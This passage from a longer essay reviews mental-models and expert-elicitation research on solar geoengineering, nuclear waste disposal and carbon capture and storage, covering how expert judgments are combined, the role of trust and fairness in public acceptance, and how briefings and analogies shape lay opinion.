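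The study also assumed that anyone who opposed research expected it to do net harm, and that anyone who supported it expected a net benefit. But one supporter compared restrictions on laboratory research to restrictions on free speech, which is not obviously a claim about consequences. Opponents can have similar reasons. *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, a post summarizing a study of governments, campaign groups and academic networks, lists eight recurring rationales, including legal and ethical ones. Someone who thinks no country has the authority to cool the planet might oppose research even if it would probably reduce harm. If that person's map showed research lowering the risk, the interviewer would treat this as an inconsistency to fix, and the corrected map could record an objection of principle as a prediction of harm.

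The paper prints one participant's map, without the numbers. Unfortunately, it does not report which arrows separated the camps, although locating the disagreement is the main reason to use the method. The researchers described the paper as a work in progress and said they were preparing a fuller version for peer review. No such version seems to have appeared, and the online catalogue EconPapers still lists only the May 2023 working paper by Rothman and colleagues.

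### Averaging the maps

Rothman and colleagues compared the maps but did not merge them. The obvious way to merge them would have been to average the numbers on each arrow across the maps.

Adding an expert B to the invented example shows what can go wrong. B gives both links the opposite sign. B thinks that research reduces emission cuts (−0.8) and that emission cuts raise the risk to society (+0.8), perhaps because B expects rapid cuts to damage poor economies more than the warming they prevent. The figures leave out the squashing function, but including it would not change the point.

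| | Research to emission cuts | Emission cuts to risk | Research to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| Expert B | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.64 |
| Average of the links | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both experts think research lowers the risk by the same amount, but the averaged map shows research having no effect on anything. This error arises because the average of a set of products is not the product of the averages. The two differ by the covariance, which measures how far an expert's answers on the two links vary together. Here the correlation is perfect and negative, since whoever gives the first link a plus gives the second a minus, and averaging link by link discards that pattern.

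Running each map first and averaging the results would give −0.64, which is at least a conclusion both experts accept, but it would make them look more united than they are. If A is right about the first link and B about the second, then research increases emission cuts, the cuts increase the risk, and both experts are wrong about the effect of research. People should therefore be less reassured when experts agree for contradictory reasons than when they agree for the same reasons.

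The averages would also be misleading in the more realistic case where the experts disagree only about the first link. If B accepted that emission cuts lower the risk, B's result would be +0.64 and A's −0.64, and the average would be 0 whether one averaged the links or the results. A reader of the averaged map would conclude that research hardly matters, even though one expert thinks it is a serious danger and the other thinks it is a serious help.

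### Asking for probabilities

The arrows in these maps are based on verbal descriptions, which are an unreliable way to compare experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk from around 2014, Granger Morgan describes members of a senior scientific committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency putting numbers on probability words. The lowest probability that one member would call "likely" was about 10,000 times the lowest that another would. Similarly, one participant's "strongly increase" may be another's "somewhat increase", so the signs of the arrows in the geoengineering maps are more reliable than their strengths.

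Expert elicitation replaces the words with probabilities, which the interviewer obtains through careful questioning. Morgan gives the example of a colleague estimating the drive to an airport. The interviewer first asks for the longest time it could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer then asks for the shortest time, and for the probability of taking less than 60 minutes or more than 40. The answers are points on a curve that shows the probability of arriving within any given time. The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it.

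Even with this care, people's ranges are usually too narrow. Morgan also warns that the further a question moves from well-tested natural or social science towards how people and societies will behave, the more one should doubt that anybody has expertise in predicting the answer. An atmospheric chemist can use measurements and models to estimate the probability that the particles will slow the recovery of the ozone layer, but nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the probability that field trials will strengthen the lobby for deployment. A large share of the 61 links concern social behaviour like this. Morgan's review, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), adds that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to research, and makes sense only where even the best available research will leave too little known when a decision is due.

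Morgan's interviewers also push experts to reconsider, but they use outside evidence, whereas Rothman and colleagues used the participant's own opinion about research in their geoengineering interviews. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out that an answer seems to conflict with another group's findings. Sometimes the expert had forgotten those findings and changes the answer. More often the expert knows about them and explains why they are unconvincing.

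### Pooling the probabilities

The simplest way to combine the experts' probabilities is the linear opinion pool, which is a weighted average:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p*ᵢ is one expert's probability, each *w*ᵢ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If two equally weighted experts put the chance that research will delay emission cuts at 10 per cent and 70 per cent, the pooled probability is 40 per cent.

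David Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objected to combining judgments when the experts hold different theories of how the system works. Averaging their estimates with equal weights in effect treats the share of experts who hold a theory as the probability that it is true, and there is no good reason to expect the two to match. Suppose two experts say 70 per cent and two say 10 per cent, for an average of 40. If the organizer invites four more people who trained with the second pair and share their theory and estimate, the average falls to 25 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about emission cuts. Keith, who later became a prominent advocate of research on solar geoengineering, preferred to work out separately what each theory would mean for policy.

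Morgan also thinks that showing the range of judgments is generally better. When experts rely on very different models, Morgan points out, the combined distribution may not represent anybody's view. Morgan is firmest about non-linear models, in which effects do not simply add up, and says that experts' distributions should never be combined before they are put into such a model. The two-expert example shows why, since multiplying one link by another is a non-linear step. Pooling each link separately gives both links a 50 per cent chance of a plus and a 50 per cent chance of a minus. If a computer then draws the two signs independently, the four combinations will come up equally often, and research raises the risk in two of them. The result is an even chance that research is harmful, although both experts were sure that it wasn't.

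Experts consulted about a serious uncertainty typically disagree, because they are uncertain themselves, and scientists come to agree through science (Cooke, 2007). If experts are kept talking until they agree before anyone has done that science, their agreement mostly reflects persuasion or fatigue.

Still, some decisions need one number. Suppose an agency has to decide whether to spend $1 million on extra monitoring that would prevent a $10 million accident in a field trial. The monitoring is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 10 per cent. One expert says 2 per cent and another says 30. The agency must either buy the monitoring or not, and if it doesn't pool the two figures, it will probably follow whichever expert it likes better, which gives the other a weight of zero. An equal pool gives 16 per cent, so the agency should buy. It can also calculate how much weight the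 second expert needs for the purchase to make sense, which is about 29 per cent. Officials can then decide whether that expert deserves at least that much weight without settling on exact weights.

The basic reason to consult several experts, according to Clemen and Winkler (1999), is to get as much information as possible. Pooling their judgments serves that purpose best when the experts share a causal picture and differ over a quantity, as engineers might about the failure rate of a valve. Researchers can also give more weight to experts who do better on test questions with known answers. This works for valve failure rates, but it is hard to think of test questions that would show who deserves more trust on the political effects of geoengineering research.

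Someone writing for the public rarely faces the agency's problem, because readers are not choosing a single quantity. The writer can keep two or three separate expert maps and tell readers that some experts expect research to speed up emission cuts while others expect it to slow them down. The writer can also explain what evidence would help settle the disagreement.

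## Nuclear waste and the questions an engineering baseline leaves out

Communicators have less need of rival expert maps for nuclear waste, because specialists broadly agree on sealing the most dangerous waste in containers and burying it in stable rock, a method called deep geological disposal. Even the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, sees no alternative that is safe and ethical in the long term. Most people have also heard of nuclear waste, and some use it as a comparison when they hear of other things being put underground.

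The dispute is mainly about where to put the waste and whom to trust with it for so long. According to *Managing radioactive waste* (Leay, 2020), Britain's nuclear industry will produce just under 5 million tonnes of radioactive waste over its lifetime, and about 6 per cent of it will stay radioactive for millennia. Local resistance can stop a repository, and the Oeko-Institut cites Wellenberg in Switzerland as an example. A US National Academies committee attributed delays in national programmes partly to public concerns and called the lack of cooperation with the public a root cause. In Britain, *Using GIS to Explore the Technical and Social Aspects of Site Selection* (Carver and Openshaw, 1996) had already questioned a purely engineering approach to winning support for a site near Sellafield.

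An engineer's diagram of a nuclear waste repository might show how containers corrode, waste leaks into groundwater, and someone who drinks from a well receives a radiation dose. A resident could accept every step and still want to know why planners chose the site, or whether the town can later withdraw its consent.

### Five experts, twenty lay people and a website

Skarlatidou, Cheng and Haklay (2012), in *What Do Lay People Want to Know*, applied the mental-models procedure to Britain's search for a repository site. They say nobody had previously followed the full procedure to write messages about nuclear waste disposal. They interviewed five experts and 20 lay people and compared the two groups' models. They used the interviews to work out what lay people wanted to know about the waste and how to present that information.

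This addition matters because a comparison with an expert diagram can only reveal gaps in interviewees' knowledge of the factors the experts included. Suppose the diagram contains corrosion, groundwater and dose, and an interviewee asks only who would pay for repairs if the operator went bankrupt. The comparison would show a complete lack of knowledge, because the interviewee mentioned none of the three factors. A list of what people want to know would include the question, and the message could answer it.

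Five experts might be enough for the physical diagram, on which specialists mostly agree, but they are too few to represent the range of views on who should choose the site.

The team turned the results into an online tool called PE-Nuclear. Its text pages answered the questions lay people had raised, filled gaps in their knowledge and corrected misconceptions. An interactive map showed the criteria for choosing a site and the effect of weighting them differently. Letting users set the weights was a sensible way to handle a dispute over values, since geology can't determine how much distance from towns should matter.

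In a later test, ten people, mostly students, compared ten versions of the tool. All ten participants ended up placing the most trust in a version with a national map, which showed how suitable Cambridgeshire was compared with the rest of the country. Cambridgeshire was only an example, and nobody had proposed putting the repository there. At the time, the British procedure considered only areas whose communities had expressed an interest, and did not begin by ruling out unsuitable parts of the country. The participants therefore valued an explanation of why the repository should go in a particular place, which the official procedure was not set up to give.

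Responses from ten people with no repository planned near them are weak evidence about a community that faces one. The participants also cared about the size of the map and whether it had a legend. Skarlatidou and colleagues hoped to help restore trust in the authorities. Good design can make people trust a website, but trust in the authorities also depends on what the authorities do.

### What a baseline of radiation physics misses

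EAGLE, a European Commission project begun in 2013, compared lay people's mental models of ionising radiation with a model from earlier interviews with around 30 nuclear experts. Ionising radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which is how it damages cells. Zeleznik and colleagues, who describe the results in NEI Magazine, interviewed around 15 people in each of France, Poland, Romania and Slovenia.

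Most interviewees thought natural radiation was harmless and artificial radiation dangerous. A technical baseline is well suited to identifying this mistake. It could do harm because radon is natural, and someone who believes natural radiation is safe has no reason to test their house for it.

The baseline was less helpful on waste. Zeleznik and colleagues count it as a gap in public knowledge that very few people knew that most radioactive waste comes from industry and medicine and that nuclear plants produce a relatively low volume. But volume is a poor guide to danger, because a small amount of spent reactor fuel can be far more radioactive than a warehouse full of contaminated gloves. Learning this fact would teach a resident something about waste in general, but it wouldn't help them judge the risk from a repository for spent fuel.

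The interviewees mostly accepted nuclear medicine because they trusted their doctors, not because they understood it. They would do badly on a test of radiation physics, but relying on a doctor is a reasonable way to decide about a scan. Zeleznik and colleagues conclude that trust, perceived risk and the chance to take part in decisions matter more than knowledge. They may be right, but about 60 interviews, mostly on radiation, can't show which factor matters most.

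Studies of nuclear emergencies give a better reason to include trust. In *Mental models in nuclear emergency management* (2020), researchers built an expert model from national emergency plans and discussions with specialists, then interviewed 84 lay people in five countries. The specialists did not know whether the public would do what the plans assumed. A plan might, for example, tell parents to evacuate while schools took care of their children. The specialists linked this uncertainty to public trust in the information and in whoever delivered it. Some lay interviewees said they would ignore instructions because they did not trust the government.

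*Lay Public Mental Models of Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Situations* covers 15 people living near a Spanish nuclear plant, probably the Spanish part of the same sample. They had a general idea of the emergency plan but only a vague understanding of each measure. They thought it would be better to follow official instructions, but that people would not necessarily do so.

Suppose, as an invented example, that after a reactor accident people who stay indoors until the buses arrive receive an average dose of 10 millisieverts, while people who drive off at once and get stuck under the radioactive cloud receive 30. If nine in ten follow the instructions to wait, the town's average dose is 12 millisieverts. If only half do, it is 20. The reactor releases the same amount of radiation in both cases, so an expert who knew everything about the release could still badly misjudge the harm without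 knowing whether people would trust the instructions.

### What German surveys found about trust

A repository does not depend on its neighbours' behaviour in this way, so researchers have mostly studied whether trust makes people accept one. Germany restarted its search for a site in 2017, with more public participation than before. *The role of trust and risk perception* (2022) used an online survey of about 5,000 Germans that distinguished acceptance of the search procedure, the eventual decision on a site, and the repository itself. Trust was most important in explaining acceptance of the procedure and less important for the other two.

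Seidl and Drögemüller (2024), in *Procedural fairness and safety in the acceptance of nuclear waste disposal*, found a similar division among 2,490 Germans. Those who thought the procedure was fair had more confidence in the institutions and were more likely to accept the procedure. Acceptance of the repository itself was associated with the belief that it could be safe. Both studies measured everything in a single survey, so they can't establish which attitude came first. Someone who dreads a repository, for example, may distrust its planners for that reason. The link between safety and acceptance is also not very surprising, because a person who believes a repository can be safe lacks the main reason to refuse it.

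If trust has the effects these surveys suggest, a campaign that increased it might persuade people to tolerate the search for a site without reducing their opposition to a repository in their own town.

The surveys also show that the form of a question affects what seems to be missing from a baseline. Respondents in 2020 could add comments in their own words. In the 1,894 comments that researchers analysed, only 17 people mentioned fairness directly, and only four comments called for public participation. Yet when BASE, the German federal office for nuclear waste safety, surveyed the population, about two-thirds said participation was essential to the success of the search. It is easy to agree with participation when a questionnaire suggests it. But many comments asked for openness or independent scientists, so people did care about the procedure even if they didn't call it fairness. Their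 views may also change once the search reaches particular towns.

*Positive aspects of high-level waste disposal* (2025) reports what 2,490 Germans wrote in 2022 when asked about the benefits of a repository. Most wrote nothing positive or said there were no benefits, and few mentioned jobs or money. But most also preferred a repository to keeping the waste on the surface, which implies that they saw some advantage in it.

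Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* reports a Swiss survey in which 84 per cent of respondents expected a repository to bring more municipal revenue. Nagra is planning the repository, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, only 39 per cent thought the region would benefit economically, and 46 per cent feared economic damage. People can therefore agree that a benefit exists without giving it much weight.

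The German researchers suggest discussing the repository alongside surface storage. An engineering baseline that covers only the repository leaves out the risks of keeping the waste on the surface, which readers need to know to judge whether burying it would be an improvement.

### Whether trust belongs in the diagram

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's definition allows an arrow wherever knowing one factor should change the prediction of another. Trust therefore belongs in a diagram of a nuclear emergency, because it affects what people do and so how much radiation they receive. *Citizens' Communication Needs and Attitudes to Risk in a Nuclear Accident Scenario* gives another example, from the recovery period. If residents prefer to move away permanently, decontaminating their town may become unreasonably expensive for each person who stays.

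A repository may leak because institutions chose or ran the site badly. A careless regulator, for example, may miss a bad weld. This is separate from the public's trust in the regulator, which has no effect on how fast a container corrodes. Some Germans explained their distrust by pointing to Asse II, a former salt mine where operators put low- and intermediate-level waste from the 1960s onwards. The mine proved unstable, and work is under way to retrieve the waste. These people were reasoning about a cause of leaks, and an engineer who leaves it out has an incomplete account of the hazard.

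The main objection to adding trust and fairness to the expert model is that it mixes a description of the hazard with politics. *Communicating Arsenic's Risks* describes the purpose of an expert model as capturing current knowledge about causes and consequences. Judging lay beliefs by such a model is reasonable when the subject is groundwater, on which a geologist is an authority, but a geologist has no comparable authority on whether a ministry deserves trust.

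The British study *Trust, justice, and expertise in nuclear waste management* (2024) shows how easily a diagram could favour one side. It used Q-methodology, in which participants rank statements by how far they agree with them, and a statistical analysis groups people with similar rankings. The study identified three shared viewpoints, or discourses, among people involved in the issue: "Managing a distrustful public", "Fair and democratic nuclear waste decision-making" and "Putting the experts in control". The participants broadly supported geological disposal but disagreed about the role of communities in the decision.

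A researcher who drew an arrow from public distrust to delay, and treated delay as the harm, would have adopted something close to the first viewpoint. Someone who held the second might answer that delay is acceptable for the sake of a community's right to refuse. Q-methodology can reveal such viewpoints but not how common they are, and studies differ in how many viewpoints they find. Cotton (2021) found seven in an earlier British exercise, and *Controversy and consensus in the design of a consent-based siting process* found four among 12 American specialists.

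More public trust may not make a repository safer, and could make it less safe if trusting citizens stop checking the calculations. *The emergence of mistrustful civic vigilance* draws on earlier research suggesting that mistrust can make policy more robust, and examines cases in four countries where mistrust led to counter-expertise, meaning technical scrutiny from outside the official bodies.

A baseline limited to physics is not necessarily neutral either. *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea* asked whether a dose of several microsieverts, roughly what people receive from natural sources in a day, might harm health. Among researchers with at least 11 years' experience, 5 per cent agreed that it might, compared with 36 per cent of those with less than a year and 55 per cent of lay people in an earlier survey. Researchers may have corrected their early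 mistakes as they gained experience, or the more worried ones may have left the field. Either way, a baseline drawn from senior researchers would count as wrong a belief that many of their junior colleagues hold.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to make public acceptance the diagram's outcome, since that assumes people ought to accept the repository. The diagram can still include institutional conduct, which affects whether the waste escapes, and trust during an emergency, which affects the dose.

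Fairness is harder to classify because people want it for its own sake as well as for its effects. But some questions about it have factual answers, such as who makes the final decision and how late a community can withdraw. In the Scottish Government's *Radioactive Waste Management* survey, 75 per cent felt they had no influence over local decisions about radioactive waste. An engineering baseline can't show whether they were right, but researchers could at least check the belief against a description of the procedure.

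The description would have to cover practice as well as law. German law requires public involvement in the search for a site, but *Exclusive public* (2024) argues that the procedure in effect excludes almost the whole population. A message could state the legal rights as facts and report the dispute over how much they matter in practice.

Researchers also need to hear such questions before they finish the diagram. *A transdisciplinary approach to nuclear waste management* (2025) describes a German team's four years of work with 17 ordinary citizens. Few communication projects have the resources for that, but even a few early, open interviews would let residents ask why the planners chose their valley.

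## Interviewing people who have never heard of carbon capture and storage

When researchers began asking the public about carbon capture and storage, around 2001, hardly anyone had heard of it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 1,205 Americans and reported in 2004 that fewer than 4 per cent knew of the technology. Hardly anyone therefore had questions about it, whereas residents near a proposed nuclear waste site usually have questions before a researcher arrives.

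Engineers had more evidence to draw on. The Sleipner project was already injecting about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year into rock under the North Sea, and oil companies had injected the gas for decades to force out more oil. Researchers could therefore draw up an expert baseline for the physical risks, but they had few lay beliefs to compare with it.

### A briefing read aloud

*Public Perception of Industrial Carbon Management* (Keith, 2001) describes a pilot study by Keith, Claire Palmgren and Granger Morgan at Carnegie Mellon. They decided that people knew too little about the technology for an open interview to work, so they wrote a short briefing on it. Each participant read the briefing out loud, which helped the interviewer hear how the participant understood it. The interviewer then explored the participant's reactions with ordinary mental-models questions.

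In a standard interview, the researcher tries to supply as little vocabulary as possible. Here the researchers supplied most of it, and they conceded that the briefing "inevitably shapes the results". They hoped that neutral follow-up questions and a group discussion would reduce this effect. The technology's name could also matter, since, as Keith noted in his slides, "storage" suggests keeping a supply for later, while "disposal" suggests getting rid of something for good. In later research, the team found that people tended to choose words like "disposal" themselves.

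The participants were 11 members of the university's staff, aged 21 to 63. None had a science or engineering degree, and none was an active environmentalist. Each had a 45-minute interview, and the group discussion lasted an hour. Four reacted positively at first, three negatively and two ambiguously, and two said they had too little information. Eight mentioned possible harmful effects, and seven worried about replacing one problem with another.

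Some of these reactions clearly depended on what the researchers included in the briefing. It covered injection into the deep ocean as well as into rock, and comments about the ocean outnumbered comments about rock by 2.5 to 1. A briefing that covered only rock would have produced a very different list of worries. The interviewers also asked about two concerns of the technology's critics, slow leaks and sudden large releases. Slow leaks bothered few people, but several found the idea of a sudden release frightening. The interviews can't show whether any of them would have thought of this unprompted. However, one participant brought up the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which presumably wasn't in the briefing.

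Even a belief that participants worked out for themselves could be hard to compare with the expert baseline. One participant reasoned that if 1 or 2 per cent of the gas leaked out, that would still be much better than releasing all of it. This is correct if 1 or 2 per cent is the total, but if that much leaks every year, only 37 per cent of the gas would remain underground after a century at the lower rate, and 13 per cent at the higher one. Researchers at the time generally considered a leak of 0.1 per cent a year acceptable, and thought that more than 1 per cent a year would probably defeat the purpose. The interviewer would have to ask which period the participant meant, and someone who had learned about the technology half an hour earlier might not have had one in mind.

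### Information moved people in both directions

Palmgren, Morgan and colleagues (2004), in *Initial public perceptions of deep geological and oceanic disposal of carbon dioxide*, used this modified procedure with more people. They interviewed 18 people without technical training, recording their beliefs after giving them basic information and again after giving them more detail. They then gave a structured survey to another 126 people.

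The interviewees slightly favoured the technology, while the survey respondents started out slightly opposed to it and became more opposed as they read more. People feared sudden leaks and contaminated drinking water, and worried that the technology would prolong fossil fuel use and take money from renewable energy. The difference between the interviews and the survey may not mean much, since 18 interviewees are too few to establish an average.

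In *Reflections on an Interdisciplinary Collaboration To Inform Public Understanding of Climate Change*, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2019), who were members of the original team, recall that participants in this work focused more on the risks than on the benefits. This fits psychological research showing that people pay more attention to the drawbacks of a newly available option, but Bruine de Bruin and Morgan think comparisons with nuclear waste may have strengthened the effect.

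*The public perception of carbon dioxide capture and storage in the UK* (Shackley, McLachlan and Gough, 2004) reports a series of meetings with two citizens' panels and a survey of 212 people. Most people had no opinion or a somewhat negative one when they first heard about the technology without being told its purpose, but they moved towards slight support when they learned that it would reduce emissions. In Japan, Itaoka and colleagues gave two pages of information to half of a sample of 1,006 adults and eight pages to the other half, who were more supportive. But research in six countries found people moving from uncertainty to opposition after receiving information.

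These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies gave people different information. People who hear only that a company wants to pump gas underground have no reason to approve until they learn the purpose, while people who already know the purpose have a new reason to object once they read about leaks. In the MIT survey, support for carbon capture also rose when respondents saw what the different sources of electricity would cost. MIT News (2005) reports that the researchers therefore wanted any discussion of the technology to include relative costs.

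There is therefore no general answer to whether information increases support. The Japanese study comes closest to testing the effect of the briefing itself because it compared two versions, but the longer version had more of everything, so the comparison can't show which pages made the difference.

### Opinions without information

If researchers leave out the briefing to avoid influencing people, they will mostly collect pseudo-opinions. Terwel and ter Mors (2010), in *Report on survey among residents*, show how easily this happens. In October 2009 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,109 Dutch adults, and another 349 people in the northern Netherlands, where companies planned to store carbon dioxide in an old gas field. Half of the national sample had never heard of carbon capture and storage, and only 5.5 per cent said they knew quite a lot about it.

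The researchers then asked the national sample which of six environmental problems the technology could reduce. The only intended answer was global warming. For each problem, roughly a third of respondents said they didn't know.

| Problem | Said yes, out of everyone | Said yes, out of those who gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 56% | 81% |
| Smog | 56% | 79% |
| Ozone depletion | 55% | 78% |
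| Acid rain | 47% | 72% |
| Water pollution | 27% | 42% |
| Toxic waste | 18% | 29% |

Terwel and ter Mors say that people did only slightly better than chance on global warming. This seems too harsh, because about four in five of those who gave an answer were right. The answers on smog are better evidence of ignorance. About four in five of those who answered also said yes, probably because many assumed that a technology that sounds green helps with everything. Only 2.6 per cent of the sample got all six problems right, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each.

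The same people readily rated the technology after reading a one-line description, saying on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would use it against global warming. The average was 4.2, and 64 per cent chose one of the three middle answers. A newspaper could have reported that the Dutch were cautiously open to carbon capture, although half the respondents had never heard of it before the survey. Terwel and ter Mors call such initial attitudes highly unstable and think traditional surveys are a poor way to measure opinion on the subject.

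However, people may have a reason for a pseudo-opinion. Earlier research in the same Dutch programme found that people decided whether to accept the technology based on their trust in the organizations involved. This is a reasonable way to judge something you know little about, but it means that their answers could change if they learn that a different company is in charge.

ClimateXChange's *Public perceptions of Carbon Capture and Storage* (2026), which drew on existing research and interviews with specialists, found that people in the UK still knew little about the technology and had ambivalent opinions of it. It also found that most people are neutral but their views can change quickly, which one would expect of pseudo-opinions. Low awareness is also one of the two most consistent findings across countries in the literature covered by *Implementing Carbon Capture and Storage in the United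 Kingdom*, which cites a Chinese survey in which only 24 per cent of respondents knew about the technology. Researchers therefore still brief people before asking for their views. In *CCS & Improved Public Perception*, Tardin-Coelho, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 people in several countries and measured how their opinions changed when they received more information.

### The information-choice questionnaire

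If people need a briefing, researchers can at least make it fair and help them use it. The information-choice questionnaire is a survey that teaches respondents about a policy choice, has them evaluate the consequences one at a time, and only then asks what they prefer. Dutch researchers invented it in the early 1980s for a debate about how to generate electricity. In *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies*, De Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij adapted it to carbon capture because they expected ordinary surveys to produce unstable opinions.

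Three experts helped the researchers define the choice between six ways of using carbon capture to reduce Dutch emissions by 20 per cent. The researchers interviewed 14 experts about the consequences of each option, and seven experts checked the resulting document. The team then rewrote it in everyday language and dropped the less important consequences, with the agreement of another group of experts. They tested it on 23 teenagers with little education and on 100 average citizens. A total of 995 people completed the questionnaire on their home computers at the end of 2004.

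Respondents rated each consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage). One option was to replace large power stations with hundreds of small fuel cells that would turn natural gas into electricity and heat. The average ratings for its nine consequences were as follows.

| Consequence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Much smaller contribution to the greenhouse effect | +6.5 |
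| Hardly any contribution to acidification | +6.1 |
| Usable for at least 50 years | +2.1 |
| Fuel cells replace large power stations | +1.2 |
| Fuel cells make supply more reliable, once the network is adapted | −0.1 |
| Many new electricity and hot-water lines | −2.5 |
| Many new carbon dioxide pipelines | −2.6 |
| Dependence on imported gas | −3.2 |
| Higher prices | −3.9 |

The ratings add up to +3.6, so the option looks mildly attractive. But the acidification score has little to do with capturing carbon dioxide, since the text explained that modern gas-fuelled plants would hardly cause any acidification. If the experts had dropped that item as irrelevant, the total would have been −2.5. The choice of what to include in a briefing can therefore determine whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, even if every sentence is accurate.

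Respondents also graded each option from 1 to 10, and their grades did not have to follow the total. Average grades ranged from 5.9 to 6.5, with the fuel cells at 6.5. Depending on the option, between 1.4 and 6.4 per cent of respondents found it so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it. De Best-Waldhober and colleagues concluded that people would probably accept large-scale use of any of the six options once they had the relevant information. They also warned that respondents could choose only between forms of carbon capture, and might have judged them differently next to wind or nuclear power.

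The ratings of the consequences predicted the grades only moderately well. The researchers suggest that some respondents hadn't made up their minds, or that the list lacked arguments that mattered to them. The questionnaire couldn't show which arguments were missing because experts had selected all the consequences in it. It therefore cannot replace open interviews, which are better at revealing such omissions.

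### Asking about carbon dioxide first

People who have never heard of carbon capture still have beliefs about carbon dioxide and the underground reservoirs that could store it. In the survey by Terwel and ter Mors, 86 per cent correctly identified cars, coal-fired power stations and steelworks as sources of carbon dioxide. However, 62 per cent thought that oil and gas reservoirs typically lie 100 metres below the surface, when they are usually far deeper. Some were no doubt guessing, since the question was true or false. But a person who pictures carbon dioxide stored at that depth has good reason to worry about it, and an interviewer could discover this belief about depth without mentioning carbon capture.

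Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel (2013), in *'I reject your reality and substitute my own!'*, describe a Dutch knowledge test that used such beliefs. Researchers held open interviews with 17 people about carbon dioxide and its capture and storage, turned the results into survey questions, and put them to 401 people in May 2010. They gave a revised version to 936 people in November 2011. The sequence matches that of a standard mental-models study, but the aim was to track opinion rather than to write a message. The researchers had an advantage over Keith's team because a plan to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht had put the subject in the news.

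The test included questions on whether carbon dioxide is explosive, whether it gives off dangerous radiation, and whether it would be stored in caves or in bunkers with solid walls. The maximum score on the six questions about where the gas would go was 42. Someone who chose the middle answer every time would score 24, and the average score was 26.

People who knew more about storage tended to have slightly more positive attitudes, but knowledge accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in attitudes. A set of opinions about the technology's benefits and whether its regulators could be trusted accounted for about 44 per cent. (These figures come from the simple correlations, because the paper's regression table seems to have two labels swapped.) The comparison somewhat understates the relative importance of knowledge, because one of the opinions was that carbon capture is necessary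 to mitigate climate change, and anyone who agrees with that has more or less said that they support it.

People who held more false beliefs about carbon dioxide, such as that it is explosive, were more likely to expect leaks with serious consequences. A message could usefully correct those beliefs. But people who knew more true facts about carbon dioxide were more likely to think that storage would be too expensive or would keep the country dependent on coal. Nothing in their answers suggests that they had misunderstood anything, but they would disappoint a communicator who expected better knowledge to produce more support.

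### What a belief means after a briefing

If someone reads a briefing and then says that the gas might get into drinking water, the interview transcript will look much the same whether they already believed that buried things end up in wells, worked out the risk while reading, or are repeating the briefing.

Researchers could test whether a concern comes from the briefing or from its readers by giving different versions of the briefing to groups chosen at random. In a hypothetical example, 60 out of 100 people mention drinking water after reading a version that warns about it. If 50 out of 100 mention it after a version without the warning, most of the concern comes from the readers, but if only five do, it comes mainly from the briefing. A study with 11 or 18 interviews is too small for such a comparison, but researchers can still mark which ideas appeared in the briefing and treat only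 the others as possible prior beliefs.

Answers given after a briefing are good evidence of how people interpret that briefing, which is useful for writing a brochure, but they are poor evidence of what the public thinks now, because most people haven't read the briefing. It is less clear whether the answers predict what people will think later, though the Dutch experience suggests they may not. A few years after the questionnaire suggested that people would accept carbon capture, the cancelled project at Barendrecht became a standard example of a plan without public support, and in June 2011 a minister ruled out storage under land until further notice.

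This doesn't prove the questionnaire wrong, because it measured what people would think after reading balanced information, which the country as a whole never read. The small percentages who found an option unacceptable may also have been easy to underestimate. In a town of 40,000 adults, 4 per cent is 1,600 people, enough to fill a public meeting.

The questionnaire also asked about national policy rather than a particular site. Huijts had surveyed 112 people who lived above gas fields near Alkmaar and Bergen, where storage seemed likely. After reading some brief information, they were neutral to positive about storing carbon dioxide away from built-up areas, but neutral to negative about storing it under their own neighbourhoods.

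## How people reason by analogy about unfamiliar technologies

People who had never heard of carbon capture and storage often made sense of it by comparing it with something they knew. At least two of the 11 people in Keith's pilot interviews mentioned nuclear waste. Someone who makes this comparison might believe that the gas is radioactive or that no town will want it, and an interviewer can't tell what they believe from the comparison alone.

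### How an analogy produces a belief

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed the best-known theory of how analogies work. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) describes an analogy as a match between relations, not between things that look alike. A pump pushes water through a pipe much as a battery pushes current through a wire, although water and electricity have little else in common. Someone who knows that a narrow pipe carries less water may correctly infer that a thin wire carries less current. They may also wrongly infer that electricity will pour out of a cut wire as water pours out of a cut pipe.

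In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes three stages: people retrieve a known case from memory, map its relations onto the new case, and evaluate the resulting inferences.

In the first stage, people tend to remember cases that look similar on the surface, even when a different case would be more useful. Gentner cites an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to come up with a persuasive analogy for a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when only the plot matched.

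In the second stage, people match the relations that the two cases share. They prefer relations that form a chain of cause and effect, and if the new case lacks a link that the old one has, they tend to add it. Gentner calls this added link a candidate inference, because it may be wrong.

In the third stage of reasoning by analogy, people are supposed to catch wrong inferences by checking them against what they know about the new case. This is difficult with an unfamiliar technology because they know so little about it.

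Earlier mental-models studies had found that people also reasoned by analogy about more ordinary hazards. *Lead is like mercury* (Bostrom, 2008) reports that people judged ways of testing for lead paint and dealing with it by comparing it with risks as different as radon and mercury, and that their conclusions depended on the comparison. People also based their ideas of smallpox on chickenpox, a far milder disease.

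### From nuclear waste to stored carbon dioxide

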